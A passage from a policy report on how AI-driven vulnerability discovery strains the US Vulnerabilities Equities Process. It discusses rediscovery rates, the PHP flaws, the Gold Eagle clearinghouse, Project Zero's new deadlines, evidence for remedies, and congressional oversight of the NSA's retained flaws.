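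Zero Day lists flaws as exempt from the board's review if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or receives them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The agency must still report these flaws to the board's chair, and every member learns how many each agency has excluded. Sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may already have, which are among the riskiest to leave unrepaired.

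Another gap is that the definition of "publicly known" includes any flaw the maker is aware of. If the booking program's maker has learned of the missing check but not yet fixed it, an agency can use the flaw without submitting it. This gap was minor when makers had few reports to work through, but it matters more now that AI scans have given some of them long backlogs of confirmed, unfixed flaws.

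### What the published counts reveal

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews, without saying how many flaws that is. Reuters warned in 2015 that such assurances from the NSA could mislead, because the agency often used flaws in its own operations before disclosing them.

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contains the only annual count of disclosures to become public. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws it had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. ODNI gives no figure for flaws kept, and it doesn't know how many of the 39 now have patches because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

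If the 29 new disclosures in 2023 were 90 per cent of that year's new cases, the board kept about three flaws. But the government also released ten older flaws that year, and it can't do that for long while adding only three a year to its stock. If 2023 was typical, agencies must have been keeping at least ten new flaws a year, which means the government disclosed at most 29 out of 39, or about 74 per cent, at first review. The 90 per cent figure could still be accurate if it includes flaws that the government disclosed only after years of use. Alternatively, 2023 may have been an unusual year.

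*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Jason Healey of Columbia University and his students, estimated that the government kept only a handful of zero-days a year and held dozens in total, not the thousands some experts imagined. That estimate is about ten years old, and it can't include flaws that agencies excluded from review without telling outsiders.

### The cost of keeping a secret

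The decision to keep a flaw depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find it. If the chance of rediscovery is *r* every year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. RAND's estimate of 5.7 per cent a year gives a three-year chance of 1 − 0.943³, or about 16 per cent. An agency with 50 flaws should expect others to find about three of them in the first year.

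The table repeats the calculation for higher rates. The figures from Herr and colleagues are shares of the vulnerabilities in their data, so treating them as annual rates is a simplification.

| Assumed annual rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance that others find one flaw within three years | Flaws lost from a stock of 50 in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND, privately held exploits | 16% | 3 |
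| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software studied | 33% | 6 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 52% | 11 |
| 30% | Hypothetical | 66% | 15 |

RAND's rate comes from about 200 exploits that one private group collected between 2002 and 2016. Skilled people chose those flaws partly because they were hard to find, and nobody was searching with language models then. Zero Day adds that the collection came from a seller who had made it available to the US government, which makes it a better guide to what agencies hold than a sample of ordinary bugs.

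Whether a rediscovery rate is too high depends on what the agency gains and what the country might lose. Suppose that reading the Russian ministry's guest lists is worth 4 points a year to the United States, and that the country would lose 50 points if a hostile service found the same flaw. Suppose also that half of all rediscoverers are hostile and half report the flaw to the maker. At a rate of 5.7 per cent, the expected loss from keeping the flaw for a year is 0.057 × 0.5 × 50, or about 1.4 points, so keeping it is worthwhile. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 7.5 points, and the agency should disclose. The expected loss equals the gain at 16 per cent, which lies between the two published rates from Herr and colleagues.

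The points are invented, and no board could measure them precisely. But the example shows that a flaw can be worth keeping in 2017 and not in 2026 even if its intelligence value and the possible damage stay the same. A higher rediscovery rate also reduces the benefit of keeping a flaw, because someone who finds it independently and reports it ends its use. The calculation leaves out the risk of theft, which would favour disclosure, and the risk that attackers will use a published fix to attack customers who have not yet installed it, which would favour keeping the flaw secret.

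### Evidence that AI raises the rate

The best-documented recent case concerns PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. A developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on how to fix it.

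For about two years nobody had found a working attack that used the mistake, and then three organisations reported the problem within 13 days. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use it to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September.

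The reports were less independent than they appear. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif was using the GPT-5.6 Sol model in an OpenAI programme, so the first two reports may have come from the same model. The programme had also led Calif to start examining PHP less than two weeks earlier. This lack of independence does not help an agency that hopes to keep a flaw, because a foreign service can use the same model or a similar one and has the same reasons to look at widely used software.

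Knowing that a flaw exists can help others find it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, wrote that one of the original researchers told his team on the Friday before the release that something was coming in PHP, and that the team found the flaw independently that night (Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Hackening*). Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reports that his agents could find an exploit for another flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). This makes the board's intermediate options riskier, because a discreet warning to a few organisations may be enough for someone to find the flaw.

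Attackers may have found the PHP flaws too. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came before the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, but at about the time more defenders were learning of the flaws, so the attacker could have found them unaided or heard about them from someone. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline when the news broke.

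One dramatic case is not enough to calculate an annual rate, which also depends on how many flaws had only one finder, and those attract no attention. The PHP Foundation has nearly the right data. Its security team has published 15 CVE records since 1 July and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If it published the duplicates separately, outsiders could begin to estimate how often different searchers find the same flaw. The US government could also help by revealing whether it disclosed the ten older flaws in 2023 because someone else had started to exploit them.

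Linux maintainers keep receiving reports of the same AI-found bugs from several people at once. Lbath and colleagues find that severe bugs at least a decade old were reported several times as often in 2026 as before. An agency's most valuable secrets are flaws like these, which have long gone unnoticed. The evidence strongly suggests that the rate at which different people find the same flaw has risen for popular software that many people scan, but nobody has shown by how much.

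Assuming a steady annual rate of rediscovery may also be misleading. If a new model can recognise a kind of mistake that earlier models missed, everyone with access to it can find those mistakes within weeks of its release. Out of a stock of 50 flaws, others might find none for a year and then 20 in a month. A board that reconsiders each flaw annually could easily be too late, and would do better to reconsider them whenever a much stronger model appears.

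How an agency found a flaw also affects how likely others are to find it. If a commercial model found it in an hour, anyone else who runs that model can probably find it too. A flaw that took a human specialist months to find, in equipment that few people can obtain, may be as likely to stay secret as it would have been in 2017. The charter directs the board to consider the likelihood of discovery, so the board could already take the method into account, but its members would need to know which tool found each flaw.

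### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the charter in 2017, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he also considered weighing each flaw's risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the government. On this view, secret access to the computers of a terrorist group or foreign intelligence service may be the only way to get its messages, since it won't hand them over and a court order can't reach it.

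The case for keeping a flaw is strongest when the target uses software that Americans don't. Disclosing a flaw in a booking program that only Russian ministries use, for example, would protect nobody in the United States. The case is much weaker for PHP or Windows, which run nearly everywhere. It also doesn't justify keeping a particular flaw if the agency has another way in, and AI may give it several. An agency that can find a replacement in days has less to lose by disclosing a flaw.

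Exploit sellers are adjusting to exploits that stay usable for less time. D'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, uses "half-day" for a zero-day in heavily scanned software, which the maker doesn't know about yet but the buyer must assume someone will soon find. She argues that such exploits still have value, though buyers have to decide earlier whether the risk is worth taking. Her company, Margin Research, works in this market and has an interest in its survival. Still, an agency that needs access for a week can use a flaw that won't last a year. The agency also loses less by disclosing such a flaw, since it could use it for that week and then report it, though the public would be exposed in the meantime.

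Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks knowledge of software flaws is no longer scarce. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he writes that attackers can ask their own models instead of waiting for a public report, and that attackers and defenders now struggle mainly to tell real flaws from false ones. If he is right, keeping a flaw secret often gives a government no advantage. His argument concerns open-source code, which anyone can scan, and applies less well to a product whose source code is secret or to a machine that costs millions of dollars.

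### Whether the supply of exploits will shrink

*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a different prediction, made by the cryptographer Matthew Green. Governments have increasingly turned to hacking tools when encryption keeps them out of a suspect's phone. Those tools depend on flaws that the phone's maker has missed. If makers use AI to search their products continuously and fix the flaws they find, too few may remain for governments to use.

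This is plausible for phones and browsers, whose makers have money, skilled staff and automatic updates. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) found in *Crash exploit and burn* that exploiting zero-days was becoming harder and more expensive even before the strongest AI systems appeared. The claim is less plausible for old routers and industrial equipment that nobody updates. Programmers also keep writing new code with new mistakes. D'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few.

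Governments could become less willing to disclose flaws as the supply shrinks. If only a few ways into a popular phone remain, each one is worth more to an agency, and the board will hear stronger arguments for keeping it. Where AI instead makes flaws easy to find, each one is less valuable, so AI could have opposite effects on decisions about different products.

### Disclosure by default

The charter already favours disclosure, which it states is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases". But apart from the duty to report to Congress, the process is set by policy, not law, so a president can change it. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it. The government publishes so little about the process that outsiders might not notice such a change for years.

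Reformers have therefore tried to make disclosure a firmer default. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposes a legal framework for agencies' disclosures, and Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* sets out seven steps to make the process more open and accountable. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, calls for a national and international effort to disclose and repair flaws before adversaries exploit them. Her abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), mentions growing tension between offensive and defensive interests but focuses on faster repair.

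A stricter rule might require agencies to disclose a flaw after a fixed period, say six months, unless a senior official signs a renewal for that flaw. An agency would then have to justify keeping the flaw secret and could no longer rely on the board's slowness. Agencies would lose little by disclosing flaws that others would soon have found anyway, but more by disclosing the rare flaw that gives access to a dangerous group and that nobody else is likely to discover. Most versions of the rule therefore need an exception for such flaws, and the rule's strictness would depend on how broad that exception is.

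Disclosing a flaw protects people only if someone repairs it. A software maker with thousands of reports may take months to get to one from the government, and an agency that sends it hundreds of minor flaws could delay the repair of a serious one. A default rule of disclosure would work better if agencies sent the worst flaws first, with proof and, where possible, a suggested fix.

### A board facing thousands of flaws

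Healey and Daniel argued in September 2026 that AI is finding so many vulnerabilities that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep. Their argument carries weight because Daniel oversaw that process in the White House and Healey has studied it for years. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release.

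The board will never review most of those flaws, because companies and independent researchers found them and have told the software's makers. The important number is how many flaws the government finds itself, which nobody outside the government knows. But Anthropic's scan of open-source projects produced more than 1,500 confirmed flaws within months, and the NSA has far more reason to search than a company does.

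If agencies confirmed 5,000 new flaws a year, a board that met monthly and considered each one would face more than 400 per meeting. At ten minutes per flaw, each meeting would last about 70 hours. Senior officials could not do that, and if they tried, they would end up approving lists they had not read.

But the charter doesn't require them to try, because the board votes only when agencies disagree. If agencies wanted to keep 2 per cent of the 5,000 flaws and agreed to disclose the rest, the board would have about eight cases a month. That is more than it seems to have handled in 2023, but not impossible.

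The greater strain would fall on the staff who decide whether to object. Each agency would have to assess about 100 flaws a week, with five business days to respond to each. The NSA has many specialists who can do this, but the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which represent the banks and companies that an unrepaired flaw might expose, have far fewer. The increased caseload could therefore weaken the side arguing for disclosure, even if the rules stayed the same.

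The government could sort flaws into classes and leave only the exceptions to the board. For example, it might automatically disclose any flaw that a commercially available model found in software American hospitals use, and individually review flaws in products that only foreign militaries use. Such rules are quick to apply and hard for one agency to bend, but they ignore details that might matter in a particular case. Staff could send the board a sample of the automatic decisions to check that the rules were working. Something like this seems necessary if the number of flaws grows as expected, since deciding case by case is better only if someone actually examines each case.

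### Flaws found with a company's model

When an NSA analyst finds a zero-day using Claude or GPT, it counts as the government's discovery, and the charter makes no exception for flaws found with AI. The same should be true when the agency pays a contractor to run the model, since the founding policy included contractors' discoveries. But if the agency's contract for the model restricted what it could reveal about the output, the agency might argue that the exemption for non-disclosure agreements applied. The NSA's contract with Anthropic isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has such a clause.

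Joint testing is harder to classify. Intelligence agencies and Anthropic reportedly tested Claude Mythos Preview together on classified systems. Suppose an Anthropic engineer and NSA staff working together found a flaw in a Microsoft product that those systems run. The flaw would not be "publicly known" under the charter, because Anthropic is not the product's maker, so the government would seem obliged to submit it. But the charter doesn't address whether Anthropic could tell Microsoft straight away or would have to wait for the board, or what would happen if Anthropic had promised to keep silent.

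A company could also use its own model to find a flaw and pass it to the government during a test before the model's release. The 2010 policy covered flaws that companies disclosed to the government. Under the 2017 charter, an agreement with a private partner can restrict what officials may do with the information. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, points out that Executive Order 14409 creates a way to assess models but no pathway for disclosing the flaws they find. The order's clearinghouse only coordinates scanning and the distribution of patches.

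The charter also leaves open when an AI system's output becomes a vulnerability that the government "knows". A scan may produce 20,000 candidates, of which staff confirm 2,000. An agency could store the other 18,000 and check one only when it needed a way into a particular network. Counting every unchecked candidate as known would overwhelm the board with false alarms. If only confirmed flaws count, an agency can put off its duty to submit flaws by leaving candidates unchecked. A deadline for checking the candidates that the model rates most serious would prevent much of this delay.

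Defensive work is simpler because flaws that government researchers find and intend to disclose promptly don't need the board's approval. CISA can therefore scan federal code with an AI model and report the flaws it finds directly to the software's makers.

### Britain and China

GCHQ described Britain's equities process publicly in November 2018. Like the American charter, the process presumes disclosure and requires a review of retained flaws at least once a year. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If they can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board that can include other departments, and the head of the NCSC can settle a dispute. That gives the defensive side a stronger formal position than in Washington, where the board decides by majority vote. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so one organisation manages most of the process.

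The British process excludes some flaws that a partner country has already considered, and the American process exempts flaws received under certain foreign agreements. A flaw that GCHQ finds, decides to keep and shares with the NSA could therefore avoid American review, even if thousands of American companies run the affected software. The public documents don't show whether this happens.

China's government has given itself a different advantage by requiring companies to report flaws to it, usually long before a fix is ready. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a vulnerability within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also forbid researchers from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's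 cloud business after an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in the Log4j software to its developers without promptly telling the ministry.

The American and British processes decide which flaws the state should disclose to makers. China's rule instead covers what makers must report to the state, and China has published no comparable procedure for deciding which of the reported flaws its intelligence services may use. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers, though outsiders can't trace a particular attack to a particular report. DeSombre Bernsen adds that China's domestic supply of hacking talent and exploits is much larger than that of the United States.

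AI could make the rule more valuable to Beijing. If a covered company used AI to scan its own products and found 300 flaws, it would have to report all of them within two days, while they were still unpatched. The rule also complicates disclosure by the United States. If the NSA tells a maker that does business in China about a flaw, the maker may have to inform the Chinese government before any customer has a patch. Having a fix ready when the maker learns of the flaw would reduce this risk. The risk is a weak reason to withhold flaws that AI can easily find, because Chinese agencies have capable models of their own and may not need the report.

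## Getting the flaws repaired

After someone reports a flaw to the maker, such as the missing check in the booking program, an employee has to reproduce the problem and agree that it is a vulnerability. The flaw usually gets a CVE number. A programmer then writes and tests a fix, and the company releases it. AI has made the reports much easier to produce, but customers are safer only once they install the fix.

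### More flaws, and more serious ones

Software makers and other authorised organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The number of records increased for every class of vulnerability. Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, and the teams behind the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser.

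The share of flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. If the records without a score resemble the others, there were about 9,500 serious flaws in October, up from about 1,800 in an average month of the previous year. The share also rose within the same issuers and the same types of flaw, so a change in who publishes doesn't fully explain the increase. But the increase began before the strongest AI systems appeared. Among the organisations that issued records in 2025, the share had already risen from 38 per cent in 2023.

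The records don't show how much of this increase is due to AI. Those that credit an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 so far this year, which is only 4 or 5 per cent of the total increase. AI's true contribution is almost certainly larger, because only 43 per cent of this year's records name any finder, and a company that scans its own code has little reason to credit the tool. But some of the increase could have other causes. For example, publicity about AI may have led more people to search with older tools, or software makers may have begun to publish flaws that they once fixed quietly.

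### Where the flaws wait

Organisations published almost four times as many CVE records in October as in January, so issuing CVE numbers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Checking a report is harder to speed up because it requires someone who knows the program. The curl team needed hours to assess the five findings from one scan.

Lbath and colleagues measured the time from report to fix in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for the flaws they find and gives vendors 120 days to repair them. The median time stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so vendors seem to have handled many more flaws without slowing down.

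That is encouraging, but a growing backlog would be slow to show up in this measure, which covers only flaws that vendors have already fixed. Most flaws reported since the summer wouldn't be in it yet. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, either. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, the highest in the series, but that figure comes from six weeks of data and 28 fixed flaws, too few to tell a real slowdown from chance.

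Chrome's developers have become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that name an AI system took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they came with better proof or concerned more urgent flaws.

Some flaws have to be repaired more than once. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the vulnerability. After a correct fix comes out, customers still have to install it, which can take large organisations more than six months.

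### Which reports lead to a fix

Many reports never lead to a fix, and the share that do varies greatly with how they reach the code's owner. The table gives the figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. OSS-Fuzz is an automated fuzzing service for open-source projects in general, and syzbot is one for the Linux kernel. Patch the Planet is the OpenAI programme that led to the PHP reports.

| Route | Programme and date | Reports | Fixed |
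|---|---|---|---|
| Testing inside the owner's own process | OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep, October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| | Patch the Planet, November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
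| | Anthropic, checked by a security firm, November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent without that check, November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW, June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |

The groups differ in too many other ways for these figures to show that maintainers fix more when they receive fewer reports. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot allow each report 90 days for a fix, while the other programmes count everything sent so far, including reports that arrived the week before. XBOW's total includes reports that companies rejected as false. Project Zero selects serious flaws, documents them carefully and threatens to publish them. The syzbot figure predates AI discovery, so the low share of bulk reports that get fixed isn't a new problem.

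Anthropic's two rows are easier to compare because they come from a single company. Maintainers had fixed a quarter of the flaws in reports that a security firm had checked and a twentieth of those in reports they received directly. Part of the gap probably comes from false or trivial findings in the direct reports, which nobody should expect a maintainer to fix.

The backlog of unpatched flaws from Anthropic's checked reports has also grown. By late May the company had reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. By 2 November it had reported 1,871 flaws, of which 464 had been patched. The number waiting for a patch roughly tripled, from 455 to 1,407, but some of the growth may be milder flaws because the May count covers only high and critical ones.

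Companies that scan their own code have done much better. Mozilla, Microsoft and the Chrome team each shipped many times more fixes than before. Their employees can confirm a finding, change the code and put the fix in the next update without having to persuade an outsider. Lbath and colleagues infer that AI discovery helps most in the organizations that make the fixes. However, their evidence is the number of fixes shipped, which doesn't show how many flaws are left.

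### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has tried to reduce the burden on maintainers by sorting reports centrally. Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse that would keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

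The Treasury Department houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, the administration didn't say which agency would run it day to day. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice of Treasury. But Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert, told Cybersecurity Dive that the department has neither the mission nor the relationships for the job. Researchers and software makers work with CISA, and they have built decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that passes reports to makers.

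The university also runs VINCE, the web platform for these reports. Anyone can report a flaw there, even anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. Automated tools analyse and rank the reports for the centre's staff, who may raise them with the maker. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle is meant to send confirmed findings to software vendors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, with advice on what to repair first.

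The plan for Gold Eagle soon narrowed. In July a senior official described a team of government and industry engineers who would rank and fix flaws. On 14 August a CISA fact sheet instead presented Gold Eagle as software for taking in AI-generated reports, confirming them and removing duplicates. Faegre Drinker calls this a substantial reduction, to a sorting layer that feeds VINCE. CISA has since planned to move to a newer platform, VINCE-NT. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use VINCE-NT after 17 November.

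Even the narrower version may address the wrong step. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reports that analysts mainly question whether Gold Eagle can get flaws fixed, since finding more is no longer the hard part. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs its own coordination project, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated" because companies have become much better at recognising false findings. Moussouris doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent much duplicate scanning, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating each other's work.

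Moussouris says the coordination centre doesn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months before anyone reads them. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, would rather restore CISA's lost staff and partnerships than build a new system.

The critics are more hopeful about the government helping users install patches. It knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, and it could tell a water company which of this month's hundreds of updates to install first. Most people who find flaws will still report them directly to the software's maker rather than to Gold Eagle, but the government wouldn't need those reports to give this advice.

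A central collection of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target. Moussouris asks why hackers would break into a thousand software projects if they could find all the flaws in one place. US agencies, as well as foreign ones, might want the flaws. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the executive order told the Treasury to consult the NSA director, among others, when forming the clearinghouse. The Pentagon helps to manage it.

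The White House launch statement and the order's description of the clearinghouse don't specify whether intelligence agencies may use a submitted flaw before a fix exists. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process doesn't settle this either, because it no longer covers a flaw once the maker knows about it. There is no public evidence that any agency has exploited a flaw from a Gold Eagle report, but a researcher worried about this possibility can report to the maker directly.

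Companies, by contrast, are concerned about liability for what they share. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects firms when they exchange information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and a senior official told reporters in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

### Shorter deadlines

Deadlines are another way to speed up repairs. When a vendor met Project Zero's 90-day limit, the team used to wait 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. On 13 November 2026 it ended both this wait and the 14-day extension. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

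The table applies these rules to the two examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*: a patch released 47 days after the report and one released after 83 days.

| Policy | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Details 30 days after the patch | Details 30 days after the patch |
| 90 days | 43 days after | 7 days after |
| 60 days | 13 days after | 23 days before |
| 30 days | 17 days before | 53 days before |

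Under the old policy, users had 30 days to install a patch, however long the vendor took to produce it. Now they get more time if the vendor finishes early and are left exposed if it finishes late. Silvanovich argues that the extra 30 days had come to give a false sense of security, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with the vendor over each one.

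The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that an abrupt change would reveal flaws while vendors were still improving their repair process. They also feared that staff would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws reported by others, and that some companies would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. The gradual schedule addresses the first concern and perhaps the third, but it does little about the second, since a vendor will still want to fix the flaw that is about to become public first.

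Vendors will have to repair flaws much faster. More than half of the repaired flaws in the Zero Day Initiative sample took longer than 90 days to fix. Even Chrome's developers, at this year's median of 36 to 45 days, would miss a 30-day limit on most outside reports. But the median in the Zero Day Initiative sample has stayed just under the programme's 120-day limit, which suggests that vendors may plan their work around whatever deadline they have. If so, a shorter limit would speed up some repairs without any new technology.

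The Linux kernel maintainers often receive the same AI-found bug from several people at once, and they have asked reporters to treat such bugs as public, which in effect sets the deadline at zero. Open discussion lets more developers help with the fix, so the rule suits the kernel, with its large developer community, better than a library with one volunteer. But people whose phones and routers contain the kernel have to wait for the manufacturer to pass on the fix while the bug is already public. Lbath and colleagues list coordinating such simultaneous discoveries as an unsolved problem.

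Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products and software sold in the EU to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If an AI scan finds a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, this duty doesn't apply, though China's 48-hour rule would cover it. The act's broader requirement to repair flaws throughout a product's support period takes effect in December 2027.

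CISA's deadlines apply to users of the software. The agency can order federal civilian departments to install fixes, and its 2021 directive normally gave them two weeks to fix a recent flaw that attackers were known to be using. A new directive, issued after Executive Order 14409, focuses on flaws that pose a demonstrable risk instead of treating all of them as equally urgent, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. That seems unavoidable when a single supplier can release more than 600 fixes in a month. CISA's directives generally don't bind private companies, so a hospital or power company can choose whether to adopt the same approach.

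### What the evidence supports as a remedy

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed remedies. A "strong" grade required a security benefit that had been measured in large-scale use and confirmed, with more than a vendor's word as evidence. Only one remedy qualified, and nobody had tested any of the 15 against attackers who use AI.

Writing software in a memory-safe language, such as Rust, is the one method with strong evidence. These languages prevent most memory errors, including buffer overflows. As Google moved new Android code to such languages, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. The method wouldn't have prevented the missing check in the booking program, because that flaw has nothing to do with memory. It also does little for the old code in which AI keeps finding serious flaws. Researchers have used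 language models to translate existing programs into Rust, but only programs of up to a few thousand lines.

Other remedies limit the harm from undiscovered flaws, so they don't depend on the repair queue. One is to remove code that a system doesn't need. Researchers who tailored the Linux kernel to particular uses reduced the amount of code exposed to attack by 50 to 85 per cent. Another is to divide a program into compartments, so that an intruder who breaks into one can't reach the rest. After Chrome began to run each website in a separate process, reports of attacks crossing from one site to another fell from nine to two in six months. The numbers are small, but the drop is what the design should produce.

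Automatic updates get fixes installed sooner. In measurements covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, fixes reached half of them in 27 days when software updated itself silently, compared with 41 days when users updated it manually. Even 27 days is a long time, because an attacker may need only hours to build an exploit from the fix. Tools can also automatically propose updates to the components that programs take from other projects. In one study, projects accepted 65 per cent of such security updates, and only 3 per cent of the updates stopped the program from building.

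Moderate evidence supports using AI-written patches if a person reviews them. One agent adapted existing fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel, and maintainers accepted every patch it submitted. Maintainers also accepted 69 per cent of the patches from the Patch the Planet programme, although they had fixed only 24 per cent of all the flaws it reported. Maintainers may well be more likely to fix a flaw when the report includes a patch, but the programme may also have written patches for the flaws that were easiest to repair.

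OpenAI's Defense Factory repairs flaws for selected partners, who rolled back only 0.53 per cent of its fixes. The rollback rate may not include every bad fix, because people usually undo a change when it breaks something they use. They might never notice a patch that only hides the symptom, as some patches did in the tests on the AI Cyber Challenge flaws. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on writing and reviewing patches than on finding more flaws.

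They also advise people who find flaws with AI to send maintainers only those they have confirmed, each with a proposed fix. Two bounty programmes now require proof with every report, but nobody has measured whether this helps. A common recommendation, including in government guidance, is to separate equipment that can't be patched, such as an old hospital scanner, from the rest of the network. This makes sense, but nobody has measured how many attacks it prevents.

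## Who can check the agencies

Nobody outside the government can look up which flaws the NSA has found, kept or used, although CVE records are public. Checking the agency falls to a few people with access to classified information, mainly members of Congress, their staff, inspectors general and sometimes judges. The public learns only what these people are allowed to release and what comes out through lawsuits and leaks.

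### What Congress receives

The intelligence committees of the House and Senate oversee the spy agencies, and the armed services committees oversee the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command. The U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* requires the NSA director to report every year to these committees and the appropriations committees on weak points in the government's most sensitive networks. These include equipment that has lost its security approval but is still in use.

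The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send a separate annual report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but only to the intelligence committees. The report must include an appendix that the public can read.

| Information | Classified report | Public appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted for review | Required | Not required |
| Flaws disclosed | Required | Required |
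| Flaws excluded from review, by category | Required | Not required |
| Disclosed flaws known to have patches | Not required | Required |
| Flaws found with AI, their severity, or how agencies voted | Not required | Not required |

Committee members can work out how many flaws the government kept by subtracting the number disclosed from the number submitted. The appendix leaves out the number submitted, so the public can't do the same calculation.

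The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has not fully met even the public requirement. Zero Day found that ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018 but had released only the one for 2023. That appendix, which Senator Ron Wyden published, omits the number of patched flaws, which it was required to include. Wyden's office doesn't think the classified reports allow proper oversight either.

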